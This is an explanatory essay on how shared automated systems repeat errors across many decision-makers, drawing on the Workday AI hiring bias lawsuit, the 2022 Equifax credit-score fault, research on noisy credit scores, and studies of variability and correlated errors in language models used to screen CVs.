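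The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting system in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of getting no offers from 100 applications would be about 1 in 2,700. But some applicants and jobs have much lower odds than others, and with so many people applying, some will have long runs of rejections by luck. His record is a reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish the cause.

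Mobley seeks to hold Workday liable as an agent of the employers that turned him down, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on a theory of disparate impact, which means that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The court rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

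The court distinguished between software that merely applies an employer's own criteria and AI that helps decide who advances. In the first case, Workday's program is like a spreadsheet, and Workday isn't liable as an agent. In the second, Workday may be liable. This resembles the difference between firms that each have their own rule and firms that share one, except that here the difference determines who is liable.

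In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday. Workday had objected that employers choose whether to turn on its AI features and that the effects could vary between employers. Lin ruled in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. At that stage they needed only plausible allegations, and Workday could challenge the decision later with evidence.

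Lin widened the case in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she held California's anti-discrimination law could apply even to people outside the state seeking jobs outside it, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. Workday says that the claims are false, that its technology assesses only job qualifications, and that its tools don't make hiring decisions.

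In September the plaintiffs asked the court to allow a class action, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked it to refuse. Workday also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

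One of Workday's arguments compares employers that had enabled a disputed feature with employers that had not, a kind of comparison the pymetrics study lacked. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so finding those outcomes in both groups is weak evidence. It would be more useful to compare rejection rates between the two groups for similar applicants and jobs. If the rates were the same, the feature probably wouldn't be the reason people were rejected.

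Such a comparison may be hard to make. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers. Workday also says the data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no information about age, so their expert couldn't analyse it.

If the plaintiffs win, the case could establish that a vendor is liable for the effect of its AI across many employers, even though each employer makes the final decision. It could also settle whether applicants can prove that effect with combined figures. Lin accepted in her 2025 order that a unified policy can have a discriminatory effect overall even if some employers show none. The pymetrics data show the opposite risk, that a vendor can pass overall while many individual positions fail. Combined figures might hide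 those disparities, but analyzing each position separately would strengthen Workday's argument that there is no single policy to challenge.

Even a complete victory would not protect many of the people whom a shared system might wrongly reject. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. A qualified applicant whom ten firms reject because their software misreads an unusual career has no discrimination claim unless the mistake also disproportionately affects a protected group.

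## How does one credit-scoring error reach every lender?

Most US lenders rely on records from the same three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, so they have fewer options than employers, who can choose among many screening vendors or use none. Ten lenders with different rules for approving loans can all reject the same applicant because they started from the same wrong number.

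When someone borrows, her card company, car lender and bank report to the credit bureaus what she owes and whether she pays on time. Each bureau combines the reports it receives into a file on her. When she applies for a new loan, software turns the file into attributes, which are facts such as whether she has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. A scoring model then converts the attributes into a number. Scores from the common FICO and VantageScore models range from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower expected risk of default. The lender compares her score with a cutoff, usually considers other information such as her income, and decides whether to lend and at what interest rate.

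Errors can enter this chain in three ways. A company may report something false about her. The software may calculate the wrong score from a correct file. Or the software may work as designed, but with a model that predicts poorly for borrowers like her.

### Wrong data in the file

Suppose a debt collector tells a credit bureau that the applicant still owes a debt she has paid. The false record can lower her score at every lender that uses that bureau. If the collector reports to all three bureaus, she can't avoid the error by choosing a lender that uses a different bureau.

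She can dispute the record, but this may not help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, investigated how Equifax handles disputes, of which it processes about 765,000 a month. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax usually forwarded a dispute to the company that had supplied the record, with one or two numeric codes to describe the complaint. The company replied with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without any review, and it did so even when the consumer had sent documents that called the reply into question. The company accused of the mistake thus usually decided whether there had been one. (Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

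Corrections could also be reversed. If a creditor sold a debt that Equifax had deleted from someone's file, the new owner could report it again, and Equifax's checks might not recognise it. In March 2022 a coding error duplicated debts that consumers had already disputed, affecting 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November, because the fix didn't repair files that had already been altered.

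### The 2022 Equifax score fault

A separate fault that spring affected scores instead of files. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The server then began using a fixed date to calculate attributes that depend on the current date. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into a live system.

If the fixed date were a year in the past, a late payment from two years ago would look only one year old, which would lower the borrower's score. A late payment from last month would not count at all, which would raise it.

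Equifax (2022) published its own account that August. Its figures differ somewhat from the regulator's.

| | Equifax | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 17 March to 6 April | 17 March to 8 April |
| Changes of 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 people, counting shifts in either direction | 139,000 people, counting only falls |
| Smaller changes | Most scores did not shift | More than 600,000 people scored at least 10 points too low |
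| Effect on loans | A small number of people may have received a different decision | Thousands of people may have received worse terms |

The two counts of large changes are compatible because Equifax's count includes scores that rose. The CFPB took its figures from Equifax's analysis, so they are not an independent check. Neither set of figures measures how many people lenders wrongly turned down.

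That number is probably much smaller than the number of wrong scores. If a lender requires a score of 620, a fault that lowers scores by 25 points will cause it to reject someone who should have scored 640. Someone who should have scored 780 will still get the loan, though possibly at a higher interest rate if the lender sets rates by score.

Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the wrong scores went to many lenders, including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally. Different approval rules give little protection if they all use the same faulty input. Lenders that used other scoring models weren't necessarily safe either, because Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes, and any score calculated from them could be wrong.

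Using several bureaus offers more protection. Some mortgage lenders get a score from each of the three and use the middle one. Suppose an applicant's correct scores are 690, 700 and 710, and a fault at one bureau takes 25 points off its score. If the fault affects the lowest score, the middle score stays at 700. If it affects either of the others, the middle score falls to 690. The score the lender uses is therefore wrong by at most 10 points instead of 25.

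Equifax fixed the fault in about three weeks, far faster than governments stopped the errors in the Robodebt and MiDAS cases. It could also measure how far scores had shifted. But correcting the scores didn't reverse any lender's decision. Equifax advised people who thought they were affected to contact their lender, so borrowers had to pursue their own cases.

In January 2025, nearly three years later, the CFPB found that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accurate reports, and that selling the wrong scores was an unfair practice, partly because consumers had no way to avoid the harm. The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, gives the penalty as $15 million, which also covered Equifax's failures in handling disputes. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that New York separately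 settled with Equifax for $725,000 over the scores of about 77,000 residents.

### When the score is correct but tells lenders little

Even when a borrower's file is accurate and the scoring software works, a credit score can predict repayment poorly. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied whether this problem is worse for some groups. They combined TransUnion's anonymised credit records for 50 million Americans with data on property, mortgage lenders and borrowers' backgrounds. They estimated each person's race or ethnicity from their name and address, and used TransUnion's estimate of their income.

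A standard measure of how well a credit score predicts default is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who won't default has a better score than a randomly chosen one who will. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. For VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, the AUC among mortgage applicants was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

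Blattner and Nelson call this imprecision "noise", meaning that a score strays from the borrower's true risk, even if every lender sees the same number. Kahneman uses the word for variation between judgments. If an applicant's score is 40 points too low because her file contains little information, ten lenders who buy that score will all get the same 40-point error and won't notice any disagreement.

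Thin files, which contain few accounts or a short history, are one cause of the gap in AUC. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less informative for people with past defaults and people who had never had a mortgage, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups. Together, these differences in the files explained about half of the gap.

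The rest of the gap was mainly among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for minority and low-income borrowers, perhaps because their incomes are less stable, but the evidence for this is weaker.

The gap seems to come from the data rather than the scoring software. Blattner and Nelson built their own models using up to 219 pieces of information from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving the smaller groups more weight in training, but neither made much difference. If the problem does lie in the data, lenders could all switch to different scoring models and still misjudge many of the same people.

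An imprecise score can cost a good borrower a loan even if it is high. A lender that knows a score is imprecise should rely on it less and put more weight on how applicants like her usually turn out. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model,

$$\text{lender's estimate} = w \times \text{her score} + (1-w)\times \text{average for similar applicants}$$

where $w$ is closer to 1 the more precise the score. Suppose the average is 600, the lender requires an estimate of at least 650, and the applicant scores 700. If her long file justifies a weight of 0.8, the lender's estimate is 680 and she gets the loan. If her thin file justifies a weight of only 0.4, the estimate is 640 and she doesn't. She would need a score of 725 to be accepted.

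Blattner and Nelson used a fuller model of mortgage lending to estimate that score errors were 2.2 times as widely spread for minority applicants as for others. They predicted that equally precise scores would raise the approval rate for minority applicants by eight percentage points from about 35%, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain would come from fewer rejections of people a lender would have accepted if it had known their true risk.

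But approvals for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also lead lenders to reject some applicants they now accept by mistake. The paper's headline claim that equal precision would halve the disparities in approval therefore applies to minority applicants but not to poorer ones. Both figures are estimates of what would happen if scores improved, from a model that leaves out differences in interest rates, so they are less direct findings than the lower AUC.

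Blattner and Nelson also used the model to remove everything lenders know apart from the score, such as the applicant's debts relative to income or what a loan officer learned in conversation. This widened the gap between groups in mistaken rejections. A lender's own information so partly protects applicants with uninformative files, and they would lose that protection if lenders relied on the shared score alone.

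### Why lenders don't learn from rejections

A lender finds out when someone it accepted defaults, but it usually doesn't find out when someone it rejected would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. If it uses a fixed cutoff and refuses everyone below 620, it will never see whether its applicants with scores of 600 would have repaid, however many years it waits. Retraining its model every month on its own loans won't help, because none of those loans went to people below the cutoff.

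The rejected applicant also loses the chance to add a loan to her file, so her next score may be just as imprecise. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit can perpetuate itself this way.

Blattner and Nelson studied rejected mortgage applicants by checking whether they fell at least 90 days behind on any other debt in the two years after applying. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one other credit product, such as a credit card or car loan. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on other debts was a good indicator of mortgage default. But someone whom every lender rejects has no repayments to study, so the more often lenders reject the same people, the harder it is to find out whether those rejections were right.

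Temporary changes in a lender's standards provide further evidence. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more just before an examination. Blattner and Nelson compared these banks with others lending in the same places at the same time. If a bank made ten extra loans and had three extra defaults, the default rate among borrowers it would normally have rejected would be 30%.

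The actual rates were much lower. Among borrowers who got a loan only because of the looser standards, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted within two years. Within each group studied, these rates were one to six percentage points above the average for approved borrowers, so banks were right that these applicants were riskier than average. The comparison covers only applicants near the cutoff, so it can't show how well people far below it would have repaid.

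A lender could approve some loans at random to find out whether it is turning away profitable customers. Suppose it refuses everyone who scores below 620, but as a test lends to 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with scores between 560 and 619. If 60 default, the default rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the lender makes money as long as fewer than 8% default, it has been refusing profitable customers. It could also compare borrowers who have little credit history with those who have more, to see whose scores were misleading. The selection has to be random because if loan officers chose the most promising 1,000, the results would make the whole group look safer than it is.

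The lender bears the cost of the 60 defaults, and those borrowers end up with worse records. Rivals get some of the benefit because they can see in the bureau's files how the other borrowers repaid. Lenders, like firms that share a hiring rule, may therefore prefer to let others experiment. But shared files can also help borrowers, because when one lender takes a chance on someone, that person can build a record that every other lender can use.

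### What a rejected applicant can find out

US law gives rejected borrowers more information than most job applicants get. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Telling her only that her score was too low isn't enough.

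If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report and explain that the bureau didn't make the decision. The lender must tell the applicant that she can dispute errors and that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must give her the score and the main factors that hurt it, normally no more than four.

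These rules work best when the file contains wrong data. An applicant who has paid off a debt can see that her report still lists it as unpaid, and she knows which bureau to contact.

She would have had much more trouble detecting the 2022 score fault. Equifax says the fault didn't change the information in credit reports, so she could have checked every entry and found nothing wrong. She might have suspected an error if another bureau gave her a much higher score, but bureaus' scores often differ for legitimate reasons, such as a lender reporting to only one of them.

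If her file is thin, the lender may tell her she has limited credit experience. This is true, so she has nothing to dispute. The usual way to get more experience is to borrow, and the lender has just refused her a loan.

### Could shared models make lenders withdraw credit together?

Financial regulators also worry that a shared error could affect the supply of credit to the whole economy. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that if many firms build their models from the same components or data, an unnoticed flaw could cause them all to misjudge the same risks.

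Suppose a shared component underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants. Banks that use it lend restaurants too much, at interest rates that are too low. When the loans go bad, the banks all lose money at once and may have to cut lending even to sound businesses. Good borrowers would be harmed later and indirectly, through the banks' losses, whereas in the Equifax case a fault led directly to scores that were too low.

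The Bank of England compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors collectively underestimated the risk of debt. The crisis shows how serious shared misjudgments can be, but also that they can happen without modern AI. Lenders also tend to cut back together in a recession because their customers are losing jobs and income at the same time. A shared cutback in the next recession would not by itself show that their models were to blame.

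There is no evidence yet that AI has caused such herding in lending. In April 2025 the Bank of England described the use of AI in credit risk management as "still in its infancy", although some firms already used established machine-learning methods to score applications and set prices. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found wider use, with 54% using AI for credit risk modelling. It also found that 63% of industry respondents used internal workflows built on outside companies' foundation models. These figures measure adoption, and two banks that use AI can still decide differently about the same borrower.

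Few regulators collect data that would show whether decisions are becoming more alike. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed the international coordinating body's members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on the use of AI, but only a few collected any on whether it was causing firms to act alike in markets.

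In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as generative models, in a way that would threaten the system. She said the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank is using simulations to study when AI agents that trade in financial markets might herd, but these simulations don't cover models that decide who gets a loan.

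To test the warning about lending, regulators would need to compare lenders that share a model supplier with similar lenders that don't. If the first group rejected the same applicants more often, or cut lending to the same borrowers at the same time, shared models would be a more likely cause. The Equifax fault reached many lenders at once, but it lasted only about three weeks and left most scores unchanged, so it provides little evidence on whether a shared error could shrink lending across an economy.

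## Do language models vary enough to avoid repeating the same error?

If a credit bureau has the wrong score for someone, every lender that buys it gets the same wrong number. But a language model may give a different answer each time a firm asks about the same person. If all ten firms in the earlier example used one language model, the applicant might get ten separate chances, depending on how much the answers vary and whether the model usually judges her correctly.

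### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats.

The software often picks the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the less likely tokens get a chance. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

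$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model must answer "interview" or "reject" in a single token, and "reject" has a 70% probability at a temperature of 1. That probability falls to 60% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 85% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be "reject" every time.

A hosted model can change its answer even at temperature zero. Computers round sums, so the order of addition matters. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00 gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.01. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that hosted services process many users' requests together in batches, and that the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. An applicant's result can therefore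 depend on how many other requests reach the server at the same time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) calls this effect numerical rather than stochastic, but an applicant who can't see the batch can't distinguish it from chance.

Rounding changes which token a model chooses only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report one run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and another in which "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four small models at a temperature of zero on 12 combinations of chips and batch sizes. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length before answering varied between combinations with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Its accuracy stopped varying when the computer used more digits. Rounding affects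 models that write long chains of reasoning more because one changed word near the start can change everything after it.

Much of this variation has no practical effect. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) treat two outputs as equivalent if they agree on everything that later steps use. If later steps use only the decision, ten differently worded rejections of the same applicant are equivalent.

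Decision models don't pick their answers at random, because a fixed rule, such as taking the most probable answer, turns their probabilities into a decision. Hosted decision models can still vary a little. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, repeated 50 requests to five of them and got the same choice 96% to 100% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had the decision model JEV mark a set of chemistry answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. When they ran a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, twice on 82 other items, it gave the same verdict on 71.

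### Four models on the same CVs

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how much such differences matter in hiring by scoring 572 CVs repeatedly. The CVs came from 11 occupations, with 41 to 65 competing for one job in each. Two decision models (Laya and JEV) and two language models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) rated each CV on the same seven criteria, and a formula turned the ratings into a score out of 100. The researchers averaged each CV's scores over seven runs and took the top five in each occupation as the reference shortlist. They then counted how many of those five were missing, on average, from a single run's shortlist.

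| | Typical spread of a CV's score | Typical spread of its rank | Fit/unfit labels that differ from the CV's usual one | Reference shortlist missing from an average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 points | 0 places | 0% | 0% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.95 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 4.46 | 5.6% | 29.6% |

The spreads are standard deviations. With GPT-6 Luna, about one and a half of the five shortlist places go to different candidates from run to run. This is partly because the language models pick one level for each criterion, while the decision models spread probability over several, so the language models' scores are coarser and produce more ties at the cutoff. An employer couldn't have fixed this by lowering the temperature, because the vendor accepts only the default setting while the models' reasoning is switched on. Laya's perfect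 record may be partly due to running on a local machine, whereas the other three ran on vendors' servers.

When the researchers added a line with a name or group to each CV, JEV's scores changed very little. The largest gap was 0.37 points out of 100, with CVs that stated an African origin scoring higher than those that stated a North American one. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's, and CVs with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower than those with White names. Adding a name pushed at most 8.2% of the original top five off the shortlist, compared with 2.9% for a simple rerun, a difference of about three CVs out of 55.

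Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant effect on scores or ranks, but this doesn't mean they were fairer. GPT-6 Luna scored CVs labelled female 0.33 points higher than CVs labelled male. This gap was nearly as large as JEV's largest, but the researchers couldn't distinguish it from noise.

Suppose a model scores one group 0.2 points lower than another on average, and researchers score each of the 572 CVs once in each version. Counting only run-to-run noise, the standard error of the average difference is roughly 0.03 points for JEV and 0.24 for GPT-6 Luna. The gap is therefore nearly seven standard errors for JEV but less than one for Luna. To measure Luna as precisely as JEV, the researchers would have to score every CV about 68 times. An employer who audits an unstable model with a single run could easily miss a real gap between groups.

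A hidden gap of 0.2 points matters less to an individual applicant than noise of four points. But the gap works against every member of a group in every run, while the noise helps some and hurts others. The study is limited because it used only two names for most groups, and names can suggest class or age as well as ethnicity.

### Identical text and equivalent text

Repeatability tests give a model exactly the same text each time. People who deserve the same decision rarely write the same text, so a model can pass these tests and still treat them differently.

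In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested this on complaints about US financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined signs of the writer's age, education, social status and home area. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and JEV then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The main results come from 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewritten versions.

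When Priest gave JEV the same text twice, the remedy JEV rated most likely changed 2.5% of the time. Two rewrites in the same style moved JEV's probabilities more than four times as far as a rerun did, and reversing the order of the remedies in the question moved them nearly three times as far as a rerun.

Two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, led to different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini and between 2.6% and 3.3% with JEV. These rates are low partly because the models seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini did so in 8.6% of cases. If it had awarded money at random at that rate, two versions would have disagreed about 16% of the time, roughly four times as often as they did.

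Some rewrites changed a fact. One AI auditor flagged a material change in 3.3% of the versions it checked, and another in 11.7%. But among versions that neither auditor flagged and whose dollar amounts matched the original, GPT-4o-mini's decisions conflicted with each other almost as often as before.

Most of this variation was not between groups. Complaints written in older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but every gap in the rate of monetary awards was below half a percentage point. Priest then rewrote all the complaints in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, but it reversed two of JEV's gaps and didn't make either model's individual decisions detectably more stable. The outcome still depended on how the plain version was worded.

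Deterministic models have the same weakness, as Laya's response to a single added line showed. If an applicant rewrites her summary, her score may change even though her qualifications have not.

### Ten copies of one model

Suppose ten firms each run their own copy of one language model on a qualified applicant's CV, with separate random draws. If each copy rejects her with probability $q$, all ten reject her with probability $q^{10}$.

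| Chance that one copy rejects her | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Random draws protect an applicant if the model's probabilities for her are close to even, but they do little for someone the model nearly always rejects. The draws at the ten firms are independent, but they all use the same $q$, which comes from the same training. If the model learned to treat a career gap as a sign of weakness, every copy will do so, whatever the seed.

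This makes the copies' errors correlated across applicants, as when separate firms find the same people hard to judge. If $p$ is the average of $q$ over all qualified applicants, the correlation between the errors of any two copies is

$$r=\frac{\text{variance of } q}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation reaches one if the model always accepts some people and always rejects the rest. Suppose each applicant in one fifth of the qualified pool has a 95% chance of rejection, and each of the others has a 1.25% chance. The average error rate is then 20%, the correlation is 0.88, and 12% of qualified applicants are rejected by all ten firms. That share would be 20% if the firms shared a fixed rule with the same error rate, and almost zero if their decisions were fully independent, so the model's randomness closes less than half of the gap.

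The CV study gives a rough idea of how alike real copies would be. GPT-6 Luna, the least stable model, gave a CV something other than its usual fit/unfit label in 5.6% of runs, so two runs would agree on the label for at least 87% of the CVs. The shortlists vary more because they depend on small differences between the leading candidates. A candidate who usually ranks sixth might well reach the top five at one firm out of ten, but one who usually ranks fortieth would have to move up by about eight times the typical spread in rank. Copies of the model would therefore select different candidates from those near the cutoff, but would keep rejecting those it ranks far below, whether or not they deserve it.

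A higher temperature would spread the chances further. With two possible answers, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A 99% chance of rejection becomes 91%, and the chance that ten copies all reject the applicant falls from 90% to 39%. But it also lowers a 99% chance of a correct acceptance to 91%, so the firms make new mistakes about people the model had judged well. No temperature makes the less likely answer the more likely one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which found that changing the temperature, other sampling settings and the prompt did not fix the lack of variety in a model's outputs in tasks such as writing code.

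Taking the majority answer from many runs has the opposite effect. It makes a likely rejection practically certain, as with the panel of eleven readers earlier.

Random rewording also has limits, because it often leaves the decision unchanged. In Priest's study, JEV's most likely remedy was the same in all 36 styles for 63% of complaints in one set of rewrites and 74% in the other. GPT-4o-mini's decision about money was the same in all 36 styles for 85% of complaints. Some of these unanimous answers were probably right, but Priest had no independent record of which remedy each customer deserved, so the study can't show which ones. If any were wrong, none of the 36 styles would have helped the customer.

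### Do different models make different mistakes?

Ten firms could try to avoid sharing one model's errors by buying ten different models. Researchers began to measure how much this helps before language models were common in hiring. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study by Connor Toups and colleagues of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The study covered 11 datasets and 1.7 million items from 2020 to 2022. On every dataset, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved, most of its gains were on items that its rivals already got right.

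The same researchers compared three AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin conditions. The models were right or wrong together more often than chance would predict for darker skin, and slightly less often than chance for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. If one model misdiagnosed a patient with darker skin, trying another would therefore have been less likely to help than for a patient with lighter skin.

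Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test on language models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another 14,042. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. In the larger group, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figure was 60%, compared with 33%.

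Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that as firms upgrade to better models, the models' remaining errors will increasingly overlap.

However, the random baseline makes the overlap look larger than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who have never met also choose the same ones. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because the test would mark every accurate model wrong for giving the same correct answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

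They also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs themselves. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, averaging the scores of all 20 models would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.5 models with independent errors. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because any quirk in the researchers' own ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

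### What this does to a job market

Kim and colleagues used these ratings to simulate a job market. Every firm ranked the same 60 applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the firms use one model with fixed ratings, they interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms each rank the applicants at random, about 0.3% get no interviews. When 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

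Using different models therefore helped a great deal. But 20 models left out about as many people as five or six independent firms would have. It made little difference whether firms chose from all the models, from one company's models or from each company's latest model. Some of the people left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

In a second version, each of 30 firms had one job, so half the applicants would be left without work under any system. Judged by the researchers' ratings of the applicants, firms made the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. They made the best hires with the latest models, which were more accurate than the others even though their errors overlapped more. Firms would have lost some accuracy if they had chosen models only for their differences. When all firms shared a model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they had ranked higher,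 as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

Applying to more firms also helped less when they all used the same model. An applicant who applied to all 30 firms was then only about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

### How training brings models closer together

*Monocultural Biases* examines when in training models become alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a huge collection, then train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. The study compared both versions of ten open models from ten developers. Each model read a job description and two candidate profiles and chose one candidate to call back. The researchers varied the name and graduation year on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They ran each of 6,080 cases 20 times at a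 temperature of 1, half of them with the profiles in the opposite order.

A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If each model independently had an even chance of favoring either candidate, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% after further training.

Most of the increase arose because the trained models' choices depended more on skills, degrees and previous jobs, so they agreed more about who was the better match. This part of the increase had nothing to do with race, gender or age, and it isn't unjust for a candidate to lose to a better-qualified rival nine times out of ten. But further training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back older candidates, with eight of the ten showing a decline. Among candidates over 45, 20.1% were excluded,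 compared with 14.5% of those under 35. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

The researchers could examine versions of one model family, Olmo, saved during training. The age bias grew when developers trained the model on examples of good answers, the same stage that most improved its judgment of qualifications. A developer who skipped that stage to keep its model different from others would therefore make it much less useful for hiring.

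These exclusion rates count candidates whom all the models lean against, but sampling would still give some of them a good chance of being picked. A candidate whom every model picks 45% of the time counts as excluded, but if ten firms each ran one model once, the chance that all ten would reject her is only about 0.3%. If every model picks her 5% of the time, that chance is 60%. The study also made each candidate compete with a single rival, whereas a real vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants.

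### Does a different kind of model help?

Decision models don't write out their reasoning, so they might make mistakes on different cases than language models do. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by giving JEV and three inexpensive language models the same written criteria for judging essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. They compared the verdicts with those of human raters on nine sets of material.

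The comparison used the 12 errors about which JEV was most confident from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to similar items. More expensive models from the same vendors did barely any better, giving JEV's wrong answer in 94.8% of verdicts. The language models repeated the confident errors of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, less often, but still in 86.5% of verdicts, against an expected 47.9%.

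Some of these errors are open to dispute, since 62 of the 72 confident JEV errors on sets with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed. But the overlap also appears across all of JEV's errors, where the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets and nine points more often on the seventh.

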